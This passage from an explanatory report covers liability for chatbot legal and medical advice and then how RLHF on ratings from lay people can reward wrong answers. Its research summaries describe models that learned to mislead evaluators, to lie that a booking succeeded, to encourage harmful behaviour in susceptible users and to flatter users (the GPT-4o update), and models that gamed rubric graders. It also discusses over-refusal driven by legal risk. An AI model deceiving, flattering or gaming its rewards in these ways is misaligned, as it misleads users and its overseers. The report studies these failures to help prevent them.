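Under Utah's agreement, Doctronic is responsible for a bad prescription renewal. Most people who take advice from a chatbot are not covered by such an agreement, so general law determines who bears the loss. When the advice ends up in a court filing, the user usually bears the loss.

### Litigants who cite invented cases

People without lawyers often draft their court papers with a chatbot, and some of those papers cite cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November. About 60% of the US cases recorded by June involved people representing themselves and 40% attorneys, according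 to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The share was higher in Canada, where self-represented litigants had submitted the invented cases in 87 of 111 decisions, according to Law360 Canada.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models. More people also seem to be using AI to write their filings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study of civil suits filed this year in two California counties. More than a third of the suits, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI writing. But the database includes only errors that a court noticed and discussed, so the count would fall if a model stopped inventing cases and began misreading real ones, even if its advice were no better.

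Judges have mostly refused to treat reliance on AI as an excuse. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records a May 2025 decision in Israel, where a man without a lawyer had asked a court to make the national science academy let him speak at a conference on AI and its dangers. He disclosed that AI had helped him write the request and asked the court to treat any "technical" error as an honest mistake. The judge praised his candour but rejected the disclaimer. He reasoned that precedents are central to a legal argument, so anyone who addresses the court, with or without a lawyer, must check that they exist. He dismissed the request, mainly on other grounds, and ordered the man to pay 500 shekels, about $140.

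Penalties vary widely, as these cases from the database show.

| Case | Who filed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Luther v. Oklahoma DHS* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Warning |
| *Ehrlich v. Israel National Academy of Sciences* | Applicant without a lawyer | 500 shekels |
| *Newbern v. Desoto County School District* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Federal claims against one officer dismissed, partly as a penalty |
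| *Garner v. Kadince* | Lawyer | Other side's legal fees, refund to the client, $1,000 to charity |

Courts are often more lenient with people who represent themselves, but these litigants have nobody from whom to recover their losses. Mr Garner's lawyer had to refund the fees for the defective petition. Ms Newbern lost part of her case, and no chatbot company had to compensate her.

The judges' rule is reasonable for invented cases, because a lay user can check whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit. Hicks also warns of AI-written arguments that "quietly hurt the client". These are much harder for a lay user to find, because a search will confirm that a real case exists, but someone without legal training may not see that it supports the other side. The court in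 Ms Newbern's case became suspicious because the invented cases fitted her argument unusually well compared with her other citations, but that fit probably made them look like the best ones to her.

### Suing the company behind the chatbot

Plaintiffs in two pending cases want the developer to bear the loss. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer says it was harmed by advice given to someone else. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the claim. She gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed more than 60 documents that ChatGPT had written, including one with an invented citation.

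Dela Torre's situation is close to Goldman's problem of the novice facing two experts who disagree. A licensed lawyer had given her an answer, which was correct if Nippon is right about the release, but she chose the adviser who agreed with her.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. It also calls ChatGPT a tool that "advances access to justice". Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the tool and is responsible for it.

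Kalish points out that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. He also notes that Nippon did not use the more obvious Illinois statute, a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services. The suit was still pending in October.

Even if Nippon wins, the lay user may gain little. The damages would go to the insurer, and the easiest way for OpenAI to avoid similar suits would be to refuse to help people sue, which would protect their opponents from good claims as well as bad ones.

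A user brought the second case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He discovered the problem because he became very ill and may have nearly died. He still has to show that the advice caused the delay and that earlier care would have helped.

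US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer is a product, for which a maker can be liable without intending harm, or speech, for which liability is much narrower. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a companion chatbot to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Wrong medical advice is hard to classify this way. A failure to ask about warning signs looks like a design defect, while a false statement about eye floaters looks more like speech, like an error in a book.

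### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

Lawsuits come after the harm, while the EU AI Act tries to put a qualified person in a position to prevent it, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (roughly the developer) must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Article also mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a hospital that left it to its patients would break the rule.

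Nobody has to comply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

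Even then, it is uncertain whether a consumer chatbot would count as high-risk. Annex III includes systems for sorting emergency patients by urgency. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks this could include a chatbot that assesses the urgency of a mental health crisis and directs the response. A chatbot that tells the man with specks in his eye whether to see a doctor today does something similar, though he has not contacted an emergency service. The Annex also covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps the people appearing before them. It covers software that scores borrowers' creditworthiness, but not a chatbot that tells a borrower which debt to pay first.

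A general chatbot does all of these things without being built for any one of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. Taken literally, this could bring the best-known chatbots into the high-risk category unless their makers limit them more clearly. But the guidelines are non-binding, and when the Commission presented the draft in May, it had no formal timetable for adopting it, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

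The medical device route is narrower. Consumer products can qualify, but the European Commission stresses that the Act does not extend device law to new products. A health chatbot is therefore high-risk by this route only if device law already covers it and requires an outside body to assess it. Device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. But whether device law covers a chatbot depends on the purpose its manufacturer states, so a company can try to avoid the law by describing its chatbot as a source of general information.

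The Act leaves a further gap for people who use a chatbot at home. It defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. The man with the specks is therefore not a deployer and, sensibly, has no duty to oversee the chatbot. But if he gets it straight from its developer, there may be no deployer, and so nobody to appoint the competent overseer that Article 26 requires. The developer would still have to meet the Act's other high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. A clinic that offered him the same chatbot would be much easier to hold to Article 26.

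One rule already applies to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Knowing this helps people judge the adviser a little, but it doesn't help them tell whether a particular answer is right.

### The US exemption for software a doctor can check

US law makes the user's ability to check the advice decisive. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some of it by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

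- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA does not have to review software in advance if a doctor can see why it recommends a drug, on the reasoning that the doctor can then reject a bad recommendation. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, the developer should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it has performed, and should point out missing information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the doctor may not have time to review the recommendation.

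Patients usually cannot perform this review, and the exemption does not cover software that advises them or their carers. As written, US law is therefore strictest where the user is least able to catch a mistake. This is sensible because, in the earlier arithmetic on deference, the same checking could help a nurse but not a patient.

The exemption still assumes that doctors who can review the basis for advice will review it well. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists could read the passages behind CORA's answers and still often abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. The 2026 guidance also relaxed an earlier requirement. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules merely because the software recommends that option alone. This spares doctors a list padded with poor alternatives, but it also leaves them nothing to compare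 the recommendation with.

General chatbots mostly avoid the question of whether they are medical devices through their stated purpose. Whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health as a product that supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Such a statement gives the company a good initial argument but does not settle the matter, because FDA regulations allow the agency to infer intent from a product's design and distribution. The result can be perverse, since a small company that sells an app to detect torn retinas from a patient's symptoms needs to worry about device law, while a general chatbot can answer the same patient's question with less scrutiny because its maker promised less.

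The FDA may not enforce device requirements even for an app that is openly a symptom checker. In a 2022 policy, it said it did not intend to enforce them for certain low-risk apps, including apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor, and apps that recommend a type of healthcare facility. The FDA presumably had simple questionnaires in mind, but participants in the Oxford trial did these same two tasks with a chatbot's help and did badly at both.

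### Liability for defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim damages from a developer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Article 4 counts software as a product, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

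Suppose the man with the specks follows a new chatbot's advice to wait, and loses the sight in one eye. The Directive covers this personal injury. Under Article 7, the chatbot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account how the company presented it and how people could foreseeably use it. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. He could not otherwise learn, for example, whether the developer's own tests had shown that the model tended to miss retinal tears. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the chatbot was defective or that the defect caused his injury, Article 10 lets the court presume whichever of these he has shown to be likely.

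These rules partly address the credence-good problem by shifting some of the work of finding out what went wrong to the company, which has the information. But the user must first suspect that the advice was wrong.

The developer could also argue that its chatbot gave him information and that information is not a product. The Directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In *Krone*, a case under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on a sore foot for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

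The man's lawyer could reply that the newspaper printed the same words for everyone, while the chatbot generated its answer from his symptoms. Software that miscalculates an insulin dose also fails by displaying wrong information, and it would be odd if that let the developer escape liability. This seems the better argument, but no court has yet decided the question under the new Directive.

Most losses from legal and financial advice fall outside the Directive in any case, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. A tenant who loses her deposit after following a chatbot's advice would have to rely on other law, as would a shopkeeper who lost profit, as some in Kenya did.

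### Bans on AI therapy and false licences

Illinois has gone further for mental health. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make decisions on its own, or produce a treatment plan that they have not reviewed and approved. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

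For treatment plans, this puts an expert in the loop, as Google did with AMIE. It also bans AI from conducting the therapeutic conversation, which makes it stricter than Vedadi and colleagues' design, where the chatbot could interview the patient.

The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and a general chatbot makes no such claim. Someone who types "I can't stop panicking at night" into ChatGPT may therefore get much the same conversation that a therapy app can no longer offer. The makers of one such app, Ash, complained to Illinois users that the law had banned their product while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the law does have a weakness here, because it depends on what a company claims to offer, and a company can change its claims more easily than its product.

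California's rule is milder. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI developers and deployers from using terms or phrases that imply that a licensed human is providing health advice. The ban covers advertising and the chatbot's output. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it, and each prohibited phrase counts as a separate violation.

The law removes one false reason to believe an answer, though it does not make the answer more accurate. Kapadia and colleagues found that even a false expert label can make a source seem more knowledgeable. A licence is worth protecting because it is one of the few signs of quality a lay user can understand. The law does not cover the other misleading signs, so a chatbot may still sound as fluent and orderly as a good doctor if it does not pretend to be one.

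### Terms that hand the checking back

Chatbot companies use their terms of use to shift responsibility to users. OpenAI's consumer terms have required users to check answers for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and not to substitute them for professional advice. Since October 2025, its usage policies have also barred people from using its services for tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Yet the company promotes ChatGPT for health questions and has told a court that the chatbot helps people who have no lawyer.

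For a lay user, a duty to evaluate the answer is close to meaningless. If the man with the specks could tell that the chatbot was wrong, he would not have needed to ask it. He could ask a doctor to check the answer, but then he could have just asked the doctor in the first place. The clause makes more sense for a lawyer, who can look up each case and already has a professional duty to do so.

Since a standing disclaimer does little to help users spot wrong answers, its main effect may be legal, which depends on where the user lives. Outside Europe, OpenAI's terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Doctronic had a similar cap in Utah until the state intervened. Where the EU's new Directive applies, Article 15 prevents developers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person under the Directive.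 According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court may still reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault, and the developer would surely cite its warnings to argue this.

In the United States, commercial law presumes that a contract term is unfair if it limits damages for injuries from consumer goods. Whether a chatbot counts as goods is unclear.

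In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay and pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. The tribunal rejected this defence because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded the man about 650 Canadian dollars.

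Mr Moffatt had a better chance than most lay users of catching the mistake, since the right answer was one click away and in plain English. If he did not have to check, it is hard to see why a patient should have to check a diagnosis. But the tribunal was considering a company's advice about its own fares, and a developer will argue that it never promised that its system would diagnose an eye condition correctly.

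### The argument from access

The strongest objection to strict rules is that many users have nobody else to ask. KFF found that cost is a major reason many lower-income users turn to AI. In CBC's *AI ‘gone awry’ made up case law, a Manitoba court says* (2026), experts said they were not surprised by invented cases from people without lawyers, because AI is easy to use and the justice system is hard to reach. If a rule makes a company withdraw its chatbot, people without a family doctor lose the most.

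By the earlier formula, a user who is right 40% of the time alone and 90% of the time by accepting an AI's advice would lose 50 percentage points of accuracy without the AI. Occasional bad advice would have to be very harmful to outweigh that loss.

But the comparison depends on what people would do instead. The Oxford controls, who mostly searched the web, did at least as well as the chatbot users, so people like them would have been no less accurate without the chatbots of 2024. The comparison may well favour current chatbots, but a company that relies on the access argument should have to show this with a trial, because the number of people using its chatbot doesn't show whether they do better than they would without it.

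Leaving the loss with users is also harder to justify when they cannot afford a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), writes that it is no wonder such people depend on cheap AI tools, and calls it a scandal that so many "have been betrayed by them". They are also less able to bear the cost of losing a case.

Liability, unlike a ban, can leave the advice available and change who pays for the mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has a million users and its bad advice seriously injures ten of them each year, at a cost of $500,000 each. Without liability, those ten people bear losses that could ruin them. If the company has to compensate them, it pays $5 per user per year and has a reason to reduce that cost. Legal costs would raise the figure, and a free service would need another source of money to cover it, but this is still much cheaper than a consultation.

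A company can be sued for a harmful answer but hardly ever for refusing to give a helpful one, so it can cut its legal risk by refusing more questions, including many that its chatbot would have answered well. The refusals might also affect the wrong people, such as the less educated foreign users whom Claude refused more often in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment. To protect access, a regulator could require developers to publish how often their chatbots refuse health and legal questions, by language and level of education, and how often the answers are wrong.

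## Training models on the approval of people who cannot judge the answers

People who cannot check a chatbot's advice may still help train the chatbot. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. Some raters are paid to compare answers, and others are users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, they may reward the wrong one.

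### From ratings to a reward

In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The widely used Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

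Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A thumbs-up rates a single answer instead of comparing two, so training on it requires a slightly different method with the same aim.

Suppose one answer tells the man with specks in his eye to see an eye doctor today, and another confidently tells him to book a routine test. Lay raters find the second more reassuring and prefer the right answer only 45% of the time. The reward model then learns the gap

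$$r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}=\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx-0.20$$

Adding more raters of the same kind measures their preference more precisely, but it doesn't make them better at judging which answer is correct. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.59 to 0.19, so it is unclear which answer raters prefer. With 10,000, it runs from −0.24 to −0.16. The developer can now be confident that raters prefer the wrong answer, but the ratings still provide no evidence about the man's retina.

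Experts can reverse the sign. If they prefer the right answer 90% of the time and supply a share $e$ of the ratings, the right answer scores higher when

$$0.90\,e+0.45\,(1-e)>0.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad e>\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 11.1\%$$

Just over 11% is a modest share, but the share needed depends heavily on how misleading the wrong answer is. If lay raters preferred the right answer only 30% of the time, experts would have to provide more than a third of the ratings.

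Lay approval still carries some information, because most people reject an obviously bad answer. Suppose raters prefer the right answer to an obviously wrong one 95% of the time. If the right answer scores 0, the subtly wrong one scores 0.20 and the obviously wrong one −2.94. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes for reward. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

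| Answer | Before training | Light training (β = 1) | Heavy training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 78% | 40% |
| Subtly wrong | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| Obviously wrong | 40% | 3% | under 1% |

Light training makes the chatbot more accurate, mostly by removing mistakes that raters can see, but heavy training then replaces right answers with mistakes they cannot see. A developer who looked only at ratings would see improvement throughout.

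In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a related bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They show that if raters favour agreement, the reward can be biased towards it too, even with unlimited data. They also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

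Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Correcting the user therefore scored higher more often than agreeing did, but a user with a mistaken belief would not know which kind of prompt he had written.

### Two experiments from 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. A model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and in a second task it wrote computer programs. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, so they were limited more by time than by expertise. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

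| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and it contradicted itself less often than before. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model misled people far less.

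Later work has weakened the result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model had received none of the passages. They reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, and correctness rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

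Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. Their reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies still shorten texts in training. They say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The rerun better represents RLHF with competent raters who can see the evidence, and its results are reassuring. The original set-up is closer to a patient rating a diagnosis, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The model being trained was also missing most of the passage and could hardly learn to answer correctly, whereas a medical chatbot often has the knowledge to give the right answer.

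Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that ratings from users, as opposed to paid raters, can teach a model to mislead. Carroll had already co-written a study of this, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure brought bad ratings.

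In another setting, users described harmful temptations, such as taking drugs. Some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The chatbot identified them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The average user would have noticed nothing wrong, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little or no change.

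Two safeguards had limited success. Adding ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to talk people out of travelling.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they had designed to reward bad behaviour. Their experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how common they are. Something similar could happen even if lay users are not gullible. If a chatbot can infer from a conversation that someone knows little medicine, it could learn to bluff that person while staying careful with a nurse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found lower accuracy for users with little education, which would fit this pattern,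 but their experiment did not trace the cause to ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

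The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its account gives no weights for the signals and no experiment that isolates the ratings, so we cannot tell how much of the increase in sycophancy the ratings caused.

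The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both the reward and the trial.

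By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began returning GPT-4o to its previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight.

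OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. For medical advice, the absence of a thumbs-down is as much of a problem, because patients won't give one for a mistake they haven't noticed. OpenAI corrected this update within days partly because excessive flattery is easy to see. An update that made a chatbot slightly understate the danger of retinal tears could go uncorrected for much longer.

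### Scoring rubrics written by physicians

One remedy is to check answers against a list of things a good answer must contain or avoid, instead of asking people which answer they prefer. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, does this for health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks answers against these criteria.

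HealthBench is a test, but a developer can use the same kind of rubric as a training reward. Suppose a physician gives 10 points for telling the man to be seen today, 5 for asking whether a shadow is covering part of his vision, and −5 for calling the specks harmless. A common formula adds the points for good features present and bad features avoided, then divides by the total of 20, so how comforting the man finds an answer doesn't affect its score. The reassuring answer scores 0. An answer that sends him to a doctor today but neither asks about a shadow nor calls the specks harmless scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75.

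The main drawback of having physicians write rubrics is the time it takes them. If writing and agreeing on each criterion took five minutes, HealthBench would have needed about 4,000 hours. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training on about 20,000 medical prompts, four times as many as HealthBench has, with rubrics written by GPT-4o. *ConRub-Med* (2026) combines rubrics from several models, and two medical experts found the combined rubrics more clinically relevant than one model's. Using models to write rubrics saves physicians' time, but it brings back the original problem unless an expert checks the rubrics.

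Physicians also disagree with one another. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians split in 22.5% of them. Two physicians would split this often if each were right about 87% of the time, assuming that each case has a right verdict and that they err independently. That is close to the 90% assumed for experts in the earlier example, although judging one criterion is a different task from choosing between answers.

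Disagreement was more common when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Conversations with more information could therefore reduce disagreement a little. *GAPS* (2025), which offers a competing benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence, which makes it unclear whether a "correct" answer follows authoritative guidelines.

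A chatbot can also learn to satisfy the rubric without giving better advice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with machine-written rubrics and compared a weak AI grader with a strong one. When the weak grader scored answers to medical questions, three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in training and 65% later. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often accepted half of a two-part requirement or gave credit for something the answer only implied.

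Better grading did not fix problems that the rubrics failed to cover. The three leading models picked the medical model trained with a strong grader over the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but picked the original on 78.4% when they did not. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

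Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. About 90% of their weight went to content or features that an answer should include, and under 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. HealthBench was less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%, but showed a similar pattern. The judges were AI models, and the researchers ran the training only once per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

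More complete answers help lay users, who seldom notice omissions, but longer answers with more false statements also give them more to check. Rubrics could put more weight on errors, though a physician can list the warnings an answer needs much more easily than every false statement it might contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports gains from explicitly checking that required information is present, which addresses careless grading but not false statements added to an answer.

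### Ratings given after the outcome

Another remedy keeps lay raters but has them judge the advice after they learn how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A chatbot advises a customer, the customer decides, and a language model simulates what happens next. The rater judges the advice after seeing the simulated outcome. Raising false hopes improves the chatbot's ratings less this way, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised.

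The researchers trained models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using language models as raters. They then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, each with a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
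| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with both chatbots at first, so immediate ratings could not have revealed which was better. The hindsight model also did better on general tests of false statements and sycophancy, although its extra training had covered only shopping.

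A shopper can see that a television lacks 8K resolution, but medical outcomes are much harder to learn from. Suppose one in ten people with the man's symptoms would lose their sight if they waited, and the rest would be fine. If asked afterwards which advice they would rather have had, nine in ten would choose "wait". In the Bradley-Terry model, the right answer would then score 2.2 lower than "wait", which is far worse than the 0.20 from raters who didn't know the outcome.

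Hindsight helps here only if the feedback records how bad each outcome was. If a wasted trip counts as 1 unit of harm and losing sight counts as 100, waiting causes an average of 10 units of harm per patient and going to the doctor causes 0.9. The reward then favours the right advice, but somebody has to set those weights and estimate how often the specks mean a tear. A simulator for medicine would need that expert knowledge built in. Training on real outcomes would avoid the need for a simulator, but the developer would have to follow patients for weeks or months, and some would be harmed before the model learned anything.

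Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction would take less work than simulation, but a patient may be satisfied because of luck rather than good advice.

### Leaving lay ratings out

The simplest remedy is to use only experts' ratings on medical, legal and financial questions. In the opening example, the right answer would go from 0.20 below the wrong one to 2.20 above it. Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person shares the question's mistaken assumptions. They have not tested this, and an independent rater with no medical training could still prefer the wrong answer.

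A developer would have to pay for expert ratings in every specialist field and recognise which questions need them. For example, "Can I drive to work with these specks?" looks like a question about commuting but may concern a medical symptom. Experts also have biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in a rater's state can distort ratings, and that training can amplify the distortion. Experts may also approve an AI's mistakes, as the dermatologists using CORA sometimes did. Debate between two AI systems could replace some expert ratings if it helps judges reach the right verdict.

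Lay people also know better than any expert whether they understood an answer, and excluding them altogether would lose that information. A doctor may approve advice that a patient cannot follow, and many participants in the Oxford trial failed to use correct suggestions. A developer could ask physicians to judge whether the advice is right, and ask lay raters to read it and write down what they would do next. If the man with the specks reads "seek prompt ophthalmic review" and writes that he would book an appointment for next month, the answer needs rewriting, even if he rated it highly.

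## Sandwiching and debate: experiments with non-experts judging stronger AI

Expert ratings are expensive, so AI safety researchers have looked for ways to help non-experts judge almost as well as experts. They test these methods by *sandwiching*, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts score the result. The name refers to the model's ability, which falls between that of the two groups.

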